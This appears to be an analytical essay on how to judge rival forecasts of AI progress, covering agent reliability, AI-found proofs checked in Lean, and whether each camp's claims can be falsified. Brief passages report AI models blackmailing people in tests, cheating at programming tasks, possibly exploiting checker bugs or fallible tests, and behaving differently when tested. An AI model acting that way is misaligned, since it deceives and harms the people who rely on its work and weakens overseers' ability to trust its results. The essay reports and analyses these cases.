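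The trend in time horizons is more robust than any single horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human task times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, multiplying the horizon by the same factor is harder at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

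The rapid progress METR measures and the slow progress the Princeton group measures can both be real. A model with a longer horizon makes fewer errors on any given task, but people also give it harder tasks, where it is as erratic as its predecessor was on easier ones. GPT-5's two horizons imply that each doubling of the horizon multiplies a model's odds of success on a given task by about 1.8. At that rate, models would need five or six doublings to go from GPT-5's 80% success rate on a 25-minute task to 99%. With one doubling every four months, they would get there around the middle of 2027, two years after GPT-5's release. This assumes that the curve relating success to task length keeps its shape up to 99%, which nobody has checked. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result.

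### Research tasks inside OpenAI

METR's tasks are tidier than most work because they come with clear instructions and software can score the results. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which draws on the work of the company's own researchers, estimates that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46% of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by task. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) notes that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model. A manager could plan around these differences more easily than around a 46% chance of success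 at every task.

In OpenAI's September data, longer tasks needed more human help. People had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours, according to The Rundown AI. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

Researchers also choose what to delegate. The success rate will understate progress if they delegate harder tasks as the agents improve, and overstate it if they learn which tasks to avoid.

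Naam used the company's data to argue that forecasters had badly overestimated AI. The 26.7-hour estimate is 133 times Naam's figure for the horizon at 80% success inside OpenAI, so that figure is about 12 minutes. Agents complete nearly half of the tasks that take two to four hours but fail a fifth of the 12-minute ones, so length cannot be the main difficulty. Some requests may have been impossible or too vague for anyone to complete. If 15% of them were, an agent would have to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, and if more than 20% were, it could not reach 80% at all. A low horizon at 80% may therefore partly reflect the requests. Comparing the agents with human colleagues on the same requests would show how much.

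### Barrier, symptom or passing phase

On the normal-technology view, unreliability is one of several barriers that slow the later stages of adoption. Narayanan argued that, for now, an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working where mistakes have serious consequences, and working without supervision. Firms that want general agents for important work therefore need people to supervise them. He also expected reliability to improve gradually over decades of use, not with the next model release. The Princeton results only partly support this. Newer models rated their own confidence more accurately and broke fewer rules, which Rabanser and colleagues took as a sign that companies had trained for both. At least part of the barrier is therefore falling during model development.

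On the deflationary view, AI agents are unreliable because they lack understanding. The best evidence is that rewording a request can make an agent fail, whereas a clerk who understands "cancel my subscription" also understands "end my plan".

Inconsistency alone is weaker evidence that a model lacks understanding. Small models were often more consistent than large ones, though hardly anyone believes the small ones understand more. The Princeton group had also turned off deliberate randomness wherever it could, so some of the variation probably came from tiny rounding differences in the companies' computers. An agent that occasionally fails a task it usually completes has the ability but uses it unreliably. The tasks that GPT-5 failed every time, a third of the total, are better evidence that something was missing.

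People who expect fast change reply that unreliability is temporary. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* answers the complaint that real work needs a success rate above 50% by showing a version of METR's chart for 80%. METR says the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar, and it expects the same at higher rates.

AI research may also need less reliability than other work. An agent can run a hundred experiments and fail at most of them, as long as a computer can tell which ones succeeded. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI's capabilities was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. But research also involves choosing what to work on and recognising a good result. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows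 AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Unreliability is a problem for a laboratory that has to check such work by hand, as it is for a bank.

### A required rate, a domain and a date

The unreliability explanation for AI's small effects does well on two of the four tests. *AI 2027* predicted unreliable agents before they appeared, and anyone can check for unreliability by running the same task several times. The explanation also implies that AI should spread first where people can easily check its work. Coding assistants fit this pattern, since programmers review what they produce, but that was already well known. A newer prediction is that unsupervised use will rise sharply in a line of work soon after agents become reliable enough for it. If agents become that reliable and firms still won't use them unsupervised, something else is holding firms back.

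A firm can use the cost of mistakes to work out how reliable an agent must be. Suppose an agent saves an airline $5 on each refund request, and each wrong refund costs $200. The agent is worth using if it gets fewer than 1 in 40 requests wrong, a success rate above 97.5%. If a mistake costs $5,000, as it might in payroll, the limit is 1 in 1,000. Where human staff also make mistakes, only the agent's additional ones count. These limits depend on the firm's finances, so they don't change when a better model comes out.

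Proving such rates takes large tests. An agent has to complete about 300 independent tasks without an error to show, with 95% confidence, that it fails less than 1% of the time, and about 3,000 to show less than 0.1%. Even a perfect record on the Princeton group's 26 airline tasks, with five runs each, could not establish a 99% success rate.

People who expect fast change could use the trend they cite to set a date for their prediction. The odds of success on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks nearly tripled between March and October. If the odds kept growing at that pace, the success rate would reach 80% around August 2027 and 95% in the middle of 2028. Two data points are weak evidence of a trend, but someone who relies on it should be surprised if the rate is still below 80% at the end of 2027.

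People who hold the deflationary view could predict the opposite for a particular job. They might say that by the end of 2028 no general-purpose agent will process 3,000 real refund requests for an airline unsupervised with as few costly mistakes as the airline's staff. An agent that did so would be strong evidence against their view. It would be little evidence against the core claim of the normal-technology view, but supporters of that view could no longer use unreliability to explain why airlines still had people processing refunds.

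Raising the required reliability after each gain would make the explanation untestable, because no result could show that unreliability had stopped being the obstacle. Someone could ask for 90%, then for 97.5% once agents reached 90%, and then for 99.9%. A stricter standard is always available. American aviation regulators, for example, aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

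There are good reasons to demand more reliability when the job changes. A task with ten times as many steps needs about a tenth of the error rate per step to succeed as often, and Rabanser and colleagues recommend stricter requirements for agents that work with less supervision. But someone who used to say AI was too unreliable to handle refunds, and now says it is too unreliable for payroll, is making a new claim and should concede the old one. People who expect fast change can cheat too, by citing the length of task a system completes 50% of the time when the work needs 99%, or by promising after every disappointment that the next model will be reliable.

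## Human help, special domains and hype as reasons to discount breakthroughs

Unreliability matters much less in mathematics, where one correct proof is enough. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems produced hundreds of new proofs, including solutions to two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Leaked answers could not explain these proofs, so sceptics pointed out that the companies had a motive to exaggerate, that mathematicians had helped, and that skill at proofs may not carry over to other work.

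### Three months of mathematics

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For roughly 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could break down in a finite time. On 8 September OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that an internal system had proved it can. The company used 10,000 AI agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026), and they found the proof about 88 hours after the first started. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), Thomas Hales lists the theorem as a "forced blowup", meaning that an outside force acts on the fluid. In November Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a stronger solution.

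On 6 October OpenAI released 722 more papers. It sorted the results into 372 groups and said it had given its model about 4,000 problems, as reported in TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026).

The Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge and Claude proved in November, dates from 1859 and concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains it by imagining that each whole number x is prime with probability 1/ln(x), where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding up these probabilities gives an estimate of the number of primes up to n, and under the hypothesis this estimate is off by little more than the square root of n. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the estimate misses by about 38,000.

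Mathematicians had long assumed that the hypothesis was true, but hardly anyone expected a proof so soon. Just before the announcement, forecasters on Metaculus expected one around 2035, and as recently as July they had expected it in the 2040s. Mowshowitz points out that many of them seldom revise their forecasts, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035. Williams reports that superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, had given a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year.

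### What a Lean check settles

All three announcements relied on Lean, a programming language in which people or AI systems write proofs precisely enough for software to check every step. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026) explains what such a check can show.

The first danger is that the code proves something other than the advertised theorem. Buzzard's example resembles Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a version that carelessly covers all natural numbers is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would accept this statement as properly written but reject any attempt to prove it.

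This danger applies to the October papers. About 290 of them came with Lean code, but in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper's claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, comes with code that proves only a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" might easily have assumed it did.

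The Riemann proof passed a much stricter examination. Lean's shared library, Mathlib, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had examined. Volunteers reported in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that two independent tools had matched Alpöge's theorem to that statement. Dozens of people had compiled the 17 million lines of code, and several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, had accepted the proof. Two of these programs come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an invalid proof.

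Lean has had bugs, some of which once allowed a proof that 0 = 1. Joachim Breitner, who created one of the two verified checkers, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that people feared an AI might exploit such a bug instead of finding a real proof. Breitner has not seen an agent try this without being told to. A false proof would have had to get past every checker to mislead everyone about the Riemann hypothesis.

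Aaronson noted that nobody had needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several without one had failed. That record is encouraging but short. A sign error forced the retraction of three of the roughly 430 October papers without Lean code. If the 290 papers with Lean code had failed at the same rate, there would still have been about a 13% chance of no retractions among them. The better reason to trust Lean is that it mechanically checks every step of a proof.

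### Companies with something to sell

In *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* (2026), Marcus complained that OpenAI had disclosed too little for outsiders to judge the October papers, with nothing about its training data or model design.

Distrust is reasonable when a company profits from being believed and nobody else can check its claim. Stan (2026) complained in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof* that OpenAI had announced its result on a call with reporters, while Buckmaster and Alpöge had published computer-checkable proofs of their own related work. OpenAI published its paper and Lean code the same day. The Riemann announcement also came at a convenient time, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading. Alpöge conceded that the timing was terrible but denied a commercial motive, according to Huxiu's *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证*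 (2026).

A company's motive for announcing a breakthrough matters little once outsiders can reliably check the proof. Suppose a company would announce a real breakthrough 90% of the time and a mistaken one 30% of the time, because it wants the publicity. Its announcement then favours a real breakthrough by only 3 to 1. Suppose outsiders then check the proof, and they always accept a correct one but accept a false one only once in 10,000 times. The combined Bayes factor is 30,000 to 1. If the company announced every result, true or false, the factor would still be 10,000 to 1.

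This works only if the company cannot influence the check. Huxiu reports that Claude wrote the core of Breitner's checker, so a suspicious reader should not rely on that program alone. Lean's official checker and several from third parties produced the same result.

Lean cannot check a company's account of how it found a proof. Buckmaster and Alpöge had a breakthrough on Navier–Stokes on 15 August, after almost a year of work using Claude and OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Willison (2026) recounts in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that OpenAI said rumours of solved Millennium problems had prompted its own attempt on 1 September. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI's model had been trained on the pair's Codex sessions, which contained their drafts, and reported getting no answer about training. If it had been, the pair would deserve some of the credit for those 88 hours. Even a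 rumour would have helped a little by suggesting that a solution was within reach.

The October release partly answered one of Marcus's questions. If each of the 372 groups corresponds to one problem, the model succeeded on about 9% of the 4,000 problems it received. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company chose the problems or how many attempts each one took, so the figure does not show how the model would do on a mathematician's own list.

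### What Alpöge contributed

Marcus also argued in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* (2026) that current AI could not have found the Riemann proof without months of guidance from Alpöge.

Alpöge's account, which Mowshowitz quotes, confirms that the guidance mattered. Alpöge wanted to combine two ideas from a simpler setting and guided Claude to the analogous situation in the real problem. After that, Alpöge says, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." Claude suggested, among other things, how long a chain of "theta lifts", a technique from advanced number theory, the proof would need. The final run of advances took about six weeks and began with an argument that OpenAI had published in October.

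OpenAI's September attempt somewhat supports the claim that AI could not have done it alone. Its agents tried every Millennium problem still open, including the Riemann hypothesis, and OpenAI announced a solution only to Navier–Stokes. So one of the strongest models at the time apparently did not find the proof of the Riemann hypothesis without Alpöge. But it was a different model from the one Alpöge used, and it lacked the October argument.

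The October papers are harder to explain this way. In *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026), Dent reports that OpenAI said most of them came from a single prompt to a single agent. People chose the problems, but they did not steer the model through hundreds of proofs. In *What The AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Means for Science* (2026), the pseudonymous neuroscientist Neuroskeptic concluded from these and later results that AI can now do top-level mathematics on its own, however much Alpöge contributed to the most famous proof.

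Anthropic could help determine that share by publishing the full record of Alpöge's sessions, so that another mathematician could mark each idea as Alpöge's or Claude's. Rerunning the old model with only the problem statement would show whether it could find the proof without Alpöge's help, since a model from before November cannot have learned the proof from its training data.

### Deep Blue and the need for a checker

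Marcus's comparison with Deep Blue depends more on the tools than on human guidance. Alpöge and Claude had Lean and Mathlib, which hundreds of people or more had built over several years, and medicine and business have nothing similar.

A checker that never accepts a wrong answer is extremely valuable to a system that makes many attempts. Suppose an AI finds a correct answer once in 10,000 tries. If its checker accepts one in every 1,000 wrong answers, about ten wrong answers will pass for every right one. Most tests outside mathematics are at least that fallible, and an AI that trains against a fallible test may learn to exploit the test's mistakes.

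Yudkowsky expects the methods to carry over to anything testable. He compared the proof to a company producing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which is too weak for a bomb, but the process that made it could probably go further. The two agree that AI improves fastest where answers are easy to check. They disagree about how much else people can check well enough, and above all about whether people can check AI research that well.

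The earlier results raised a fair suspicion that AI was solving whichever famous problems happened to suit it. The Riemann hypothesis answers that suspicion because it was chosen as a warning sign in advance, over three decades ago by Yudkowsky's account.

A sign named in advance can still be unreliable. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would need general intelligence, and Deep Blue proved him wrong. Williams's best-known example for the Riemann hypothesis is also weaker than a forecast. In Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, an AI told to prove the hypothesis turns the solar system into a computer. The story illustrates how a goal could go wrong, but it doesn't imply that any AI able to find the proof would be dangerous.

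Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a rival proof without using AI. The draft is more than 900 pages long and still has problems. If it holds up, one person was able to prove the Riemann hypothesis in 2026, and an AI's success would be somewhat less extraordinary than the forecasts suggested.

The comparison with Deep Blue fits the set-up around Claude better than it fits Claude itself. Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas people use Claude to write programs, summarise contracts and plan holidays. Claude may do those things much worse than mathematics, but it does not have to be rebuilt for each one.

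### A proof too long to read

Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede raise a different objection in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They argue that mathematicians should be able to understand and share a proof, so that anyone with the right training can check it for themselves and use its ideas elsewhere. The text version of the Riemann proof runs to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge did not publish it, and announced the result before understanding all the mathematics around it.

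If the purpose of mathematics is understanding, there is a strong case that most of the work remains. A reader who trusts the proof checker Lean can know that a hypothesis is true but learn very little about why. Philosophers made similar complaints after 1976, when mathematicians used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map.

The objection is much weaker as a reason to doubt what AI can do. The difficulty of finding a proof does not depend on whether people enjoy reading it. An unreadable proof is some evidence against the idea that Alpöge supplied everything important. The objection may also be temporary, since Alpöge expects others to simplify the argument greatly. If mathematicians can teach the proof's main ideas in a graduate course by 2030, it will have met De Toffoli and Duede's standard. If they find only thousands of separate calculations, Marcus's description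 of it as brute force will look right.

### Patel's change of mind

Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind about AI timelines a week before the Riemann proof. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he wrote that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

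Patel concedes that current AI solves well-defined problems but shows little ability to ask deep new questions. This is a serious limitation in mathematics, because people want theories that help them understand. AI companies mostly want a training method that works, whether or not anyone understands why. He therefore expects the same narrow skill to be worth more in AI research than in mathematics.

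Researchers can also score much of AI research, for example by measuring how well a model predicts text it has not seen or how quickly it learns an unfamiliar video game. Improvements to the underlying methods also tend to spread to other tasks. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for translation, and they first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming. Patel expects AI systems specialized in this research to make as much progress in one year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6, and to produce general ability as a result.

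Patel still believes that the models lack ordinary abilities. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he said that GPT-6 "can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor." He seems to have changed his mind about an auxiliary hypothesis, that AI would need to learn on the job as people do before it could automate AI research. This change is unusually easy to examine because others can dispute the new assumption directly.

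In a reply to the essay, Cindy Wu argued that most of the work lies in defining a score that AI cannot game. Patel answered that prediction of unseen text is already such a score, and that ordinary machine-learning researchers make most improvements to training data by filtering it better or generating more. That answers only part of the objection, because a model can predict text better and still be a poor assistant, and a method that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. Finding out can take an expensive training run, whereas Lean can check a proposed step of a proof with little computation.

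Patel also cited evidence from AI research itself, which is more directly relevant to his conclusion. METR spent three months inside Anthropic and found that the company's progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because of AI. Anthropic itself estimated that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Neither finding shows that the faster work has produced more general models.

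Patel gave no earlier probability, so the exact size of this update is unknown. Someone who went from 20% to 60% on superintelligence by 2030 would multiply the odds by six. Proofs alone hardly justify that, since people who expect slower change can also explain rapid progress where answers are easy to check. METR's finding might justify more of the increase.

### The four tests

The explanations differ most in whether they make new predictions and whether they set a limit:

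| Explanation | Stated before the surprise? | Can outsiders check it? | New prediction | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies exaggerate | Yes. Researchers published guidelines calling for open science in June | The proofs, yes. The methods, only with the companies' help | Outsiders who repeat the work will do worse | It stops applying once outsiders repeat the work |
| Humans did the hard part | Not for these results | Yes, with full records | The same models will fail at similar problems without experts | Marcus gives none |
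| Mathematics has perfect checkers | Yes, by Marcus's account | Yes | Progress will be slower in medicine and business | Marcus does not say how much slower |
| The success is like Deep Blue's | The precedent is old, but the comparison came afterwards | Only over time | The methods will change little outside mathematics | Marcus gives no date |
| Nobody understands the proof | Yes, about earlier computer proofs | Yes | None about AI's abilities | It ends when people understand the proof |
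| The methods extend to anything testable (Yudkowsky) | Yudkowsky says people had named the warning sign | Yes | AI will become very good at AI research | Yudkowsky gives no date |

Marcus links to a 2024 post in which, he says, he predicted that verifiable methods would help mathematics more than other fields. That supports the checker explanation, because he did not have to invent it for the Riemann proof. It is weaker evidence against his opponents, because Yudkowsky and Patel now expect the same pattern. The prediction would support the deflationary view in particular only if it included a further claim, for example that skill at checkable tasks will not produce an AI able to do much else by a certain year.

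The human-guidance explanation has the opposite weakness. It could be completely right about November and still be out of date within a year, as the October papers suggest. Someone who relies on it should name a problem that no AI will solve in 2027 without an expert's help.

### Evidence from outside mathematics

Some results outside mathematics, though from only a handful of tests, fit the part on which Marcus and Yudkowsky agree. GPT-6 Astra's gains were large in attacking software, where a computer can check whether an attack worked, but tiny in biology. No model met Epoch AI's standard for office work.

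Other sciences offer a clearer comparison. Neuroskeptic expects physics to benefit quickly because so much of it depends on getting the mathematics right, while biology is held back mostly by a lack of data, and data are never as certain as a proof. If AI soon speeds up biology as much as mathematics, the lack of a perfect checker was not a serious obstacle. Marcus will have been right about an important limit if physics advances quickly and biology barely changes by 2030.

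Breakthroughs in AI research would do the most to decide between these views. If AI systems discovered a new training method, outsiders confirmed it, and models trained with it improved at jobs nobody had trained them for, such as video editing, that would be strong evidence for Patel's argument and would seriously weaken the comparison with Deep Blue. If research sped up but models kept improving only at mathematics and code, that would be evidence for Marcus.

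In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a discussion on Patel's podcast, Ege Erdil predicted that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online shop, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Beating the games would be weak evidence in this dispute, since a game shows plainly who has won. Laundry is a better test, because the cloth lies differently each time and no software can prove that a shirt is folded properly. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence by the end of 2027, while Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, so a robot that folds shirts would fit both forecasts.

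## Charges that each view cannot be proved wrong, and its record of dated predictions

A laundry-folding robot would fit two opposed forecasts, and results like that let each side suspect that nothing would prove the other wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor partly invited the charge that their view can't be proved wrong by admitting that many readers find their thesis "almost tautological". In 2025 Erdil and two colleagues made the same charge against people who think superintelligence will kill everyone. Both camps have also published dated predictions that others can check, and some of those dates have passed.

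### What people mean by "unfalsifiable"

The harshest version of the complaint is that no evidence could ever count against a view. "AI will affect society in ways that depend on how people use it" is true whatever happens. Nothing can support such a claim either, because a person's confidence today has to equal the average of what it will be after each possible result, weighted by how likely the results are:

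P(h) = P(h|e)P(e) + P(h|not e)P(not e)

If seeing a piece of evidence would raise someone's confidence in a view, failing to see it has to lower that confidence. Suppose someone is 50% sure of fast change, gives AI a 10% chance of proving a famous conjecture this year, and would go up to 70% if it did. If the year ends without a proof, they should drop to about 48%. The drop is easy to ignore because it is small, and it is small because they thought a proof was unlikely. But anyone who now cites AI's famous proofs of 2026 as evidence for fast change should have become slightly less confident of it after each earlier year without one.

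Other views can be tested, but only late in the period they cover. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance to AI transforming the economy within ten years, with every year equally likely. If the transformation hasn't happened, the chance of it happening by the original deadline should fall to 47% after one year, 33% after five and 9% after nine. It would be unfair to demand a refutation after the first year, but the forecaster could not honestly still give 50% after the ninth.

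A third complaint is that a view's defenders make testable forecasts, and each time the year they named passes and the forecast fails, they name another.

Moving a predicted date back is not always a bad sign. If an event has a 10% chance of happening in any given year, the median wait is always between six and seven years, so even a forecaster who has the probability right will move the median date back by a year after each year without the event. The forecaster should become less confident in the 10% figure as those years accumulate, because twenty in a row would have only a 12% chance of happening if it were correct.

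### What several excuses cost together

Suppose a forecaster predicted an economic boom by 2026 and now needs four explanations for four surprises. If each explanation has a 50% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all four are true is 1/16. Someone who judges them one at a time may find each reasonable and not notice that all four are unlikely to be true together.

Rival views may need excuses too, so 1/16 is not the probability that the forecaster's core claim is true. If a rival needs three excuses of the same quality, its figure is 1/8, and the comparison favours the rival by only 2 to 1.

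The explanations may also share a cause. Imagine that AI agents are unreliable, and that this is why firms have not reorganised, productivity is flat, few people have lost their jobs and managers still check everything. Say there is a 50% chance that agents are that unreliable. Each of the four surprises is 90% likely if they are, and 10% likely if they are not. Every surprise is still half likely when considered alone, but the chance of all four is now

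0.5 × 0.9⁴ + 0.5 × 0.1⁴ ≈ 0.33

That is more than five times 1/16. So counting a forecaster's excuses is a poor way to judge the forecaster unless one also asks how the excuses are related. But because the four explanations share a cause, the forecaster loses all of them at once if agents turn out to be reliable.

### A thesis that a breakthrough should not weaken

Taken alone, Narayanan and Kapoor's advice that a breakthrough should not change anyone's mind about their view sounds like immunity to evidence.

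Narayanan and Kapoor reply in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that their thesis concerns what happens after a capability exists, and that they never predicted AI would hit a wall. This is a good defence against the harshest charge, because someone with a theory about how long railways take to build need not revise it when an engineer invents a faster locomotive. The evidence that could refute their thesis is economic, and most of it is years away.

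The defence is weaker for Narayanan and Kapoor's broader statement of their thesis, that anyone who shares their causal account already subscribes to the view. Kokotajlo could agree that a long chain of events connects a new capability to its effects on society, and still expect the chain to take three years. The two camps disagree over Narayanan and Kapoor's further claim that it takes decades. They should be judged on that claim because it can be wrong.

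When the *AI 2027* team pressed Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for a picture of 2035 or 2045, they declined, because they think such scenarios are meaningful only within the other side's worldview. They would rather measure the present better, and they plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests AI agents, into a warning system that shows when agents become capable enough to transform real work. Reaching that point, they wrote, would "much more acutely stress" their claims about barriers outside the technology. This is a real concession to testing, but nobody can use the test until it has numerical thresholds.

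Narayanan and Kapoor's view also makes an exception for recursive self-improvement. In 2025 they wrote that AI researchers were "nowhere close" to it. In July 2026, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan asked his audience to suppose that a company achieved it within a year. His "unless and until" clause covers any discontinuity that makes future impacts look very different from past ones.

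Read literally, that exception makes the framework impossible to prove wrong, because the framework would apply only until AI's impacts stopped fitting it. But the rest of the talk supports a better reading. Narayanan separates four things that people tend to conflate: recursive self-improvement, humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence. He argues that none of them automatically leads to the others. For example, a company that automated its own research would still have to wait 10 to 15 years for clinical trials of a new drug. He also predicts that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

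That prediction turns the exception into a demanding test. If a company automated its AI research in 2027 and most office workers had lost their jobs by 2030, Narayanan would be wrong about the case his opponents care about most. He would be right about that case if employment had hardly changed by then.

The trigger remains loosely defined. Narayanan describes a range, from software that tries out many small changes and keeps the ones that work, which he calls "glorified hyperparameter search", to AI that replaces the creativity of hundreds of thousands of researchers worldwide. Unless he fixes a point on that range, a defender could dismiss a quiet aftermath as irrelevant or excuse an upheaval as an exception. Narayanan should say which point counts before a company claims to have reached it.

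The lower end may already have been reached. METR's investigation of Anthropic used an index that combines many tests, mostly with clear goals and checkable answers. According to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year on this index before October 2025 and about 29 a year afterwards. METR estimated the speedup at 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), but other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the extra speed by October 2026. METR also concluded that growth in training computation did not explain the change, but the public version of its report omits the evidence for this.

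If both central estimates are right, Anthropic is progressing about 1.7 times as fast as it would without AI. Narayanan can accept that, since he expected early self-improvement to show up in tasks that a computer can check. He would find it harder to accept a similar acceleration in work that needs judgement and originality.

### Catastrophe without early signs

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) respond to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AIs trained by anything like present methods will acquire goals alien to ours and will kill everyone once they are powerful enough. Someone can expect fast change without believing this, or believe it and still expect superintelligence to take fifty years.

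The three critics, who founded the AI company Mechanize, agree that it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as proof. But they argue that a theory about how training shapes an AI's goals ought to predict something about existing AIs. Millions of people use these systems every day, often in situations unlike anything in their training, and rarely if ever catch one plotting against humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that chatbots are "noisy sources of evidence", because companies train them to seem friendly. Barnett and the other two critics reply that one could say the same of a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office, since that person might be generous or might be planning to poison everyone.

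Yudkowsky and Soares do cite bad behaviour by existing models. Some blackmailed people in tests, one regularly cheated at programming tasks, and Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, called itself "MechaHitler". Both writers say a theory of alien drives predicts this behaviour. Barnett and colleagues think all of it looks distinctly human.

S.K. replies point by point in *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*. S.K. argues that no present model could survive without people or take over the world, so a model with that goal would gain nothing by trying. S.K. adds that some behaviour was strange, such as the fixation on spirals that OpenAI's GPT-4o developed, and that human drives would not be reassuring either, given what some humans have done with power.

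The point about weak models is correct, and it limits how much their good behaviour counts against Yudkowsky and Soares. Suppose the absence of any serious plot so far had a probability of 0.9 if they are right and 0.99 if they are wrong. The Bayes factor against them would be only 1.1. But the formula for expected confidence also applies here. If blackmail in a test makes their theory more likely, a model resisting the same temptation must make it less likely, at least slightly. And if present models provide little evidence either way, near-certainty that everyone will die has to rest almost entirely on the theoretical argument.

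Defenders of such predictions sometimes say that an end point can be easier to foresee than the path to it. This is true of an ice cube on a warm table, since nobody can predict its exact shape after ten minutes. But anyone who expects it to melt can predict that it will be smaller by then. A theory that supports a confident prediction about the end point should usually support some predictions about the path too. For instance, one might be that as models get better at telling a test from real use, their behaviour in the two will differ more.

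The critics face a similar problem. They expect companies to keep making AI safer by releasing it, finding faults and fixing them. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks* notes that the critics are not arguing against safety research, which they expect to work. If these fixes work until an AI becomes too powerful to correct, the record up to then will fit both theories.

Hickey's *The unfalsifiable belief in doomsday superintelligence* makes a related complaint. Hickey found that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* lists separate routes to extinction, so that ruling out one only led to another. Evidence can still weaken such an argument, however. If four independent routes each have a 20% chance of leading to disaster, the overall chance is 59%, and ruling one out lowers it to 49%. The argument would be immune to evidence only if its defenders added a new route each time one was ruled out.

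Kokotajlo, replying to Hickey, rejected nearly all of the complaint but conceded that the book would have been more impressive if it had made bold near-term predictions that came true. He wrote that the book was "weakly unfalsifiable", like almost every book about almost everything.

### Dates that moved in both directions

The other charge against the fast-change view is that its predicted dates keep moving. After the *AI 2027* team lengthened its timelines during 2025, the *Guardian* ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The team objected in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that newspapers had compared its old most likely year with its new medians.

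A forecast's most likely year can be well before its median. Someone who gives 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 12% to 2029 and 10% to 2030, with the rest spread over later years, has 2027 as the most likely year and 2030 as the median. If 2027 passes without the predicted event, the forecast's most likely year was wrong, but this is only weak evidence against the forecast, which gave 80% to later years. The AI Futures Project admitted that it had not reported its old medians very prominently. Lifland told AXRP that one could debate whether the scenario's timing represented the median or the most likely outcome. A forecaster who doesn't specify which one a date represents can later choose the reading that makes the forecast look more accurate.

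The later revisions went the other way:

| Date | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Full automation of coding | Kokotajlo's median was 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median was mid 2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of it before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027, according to every forecaster on the team |

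The team defines a superhuman AI researcher roughly as an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.

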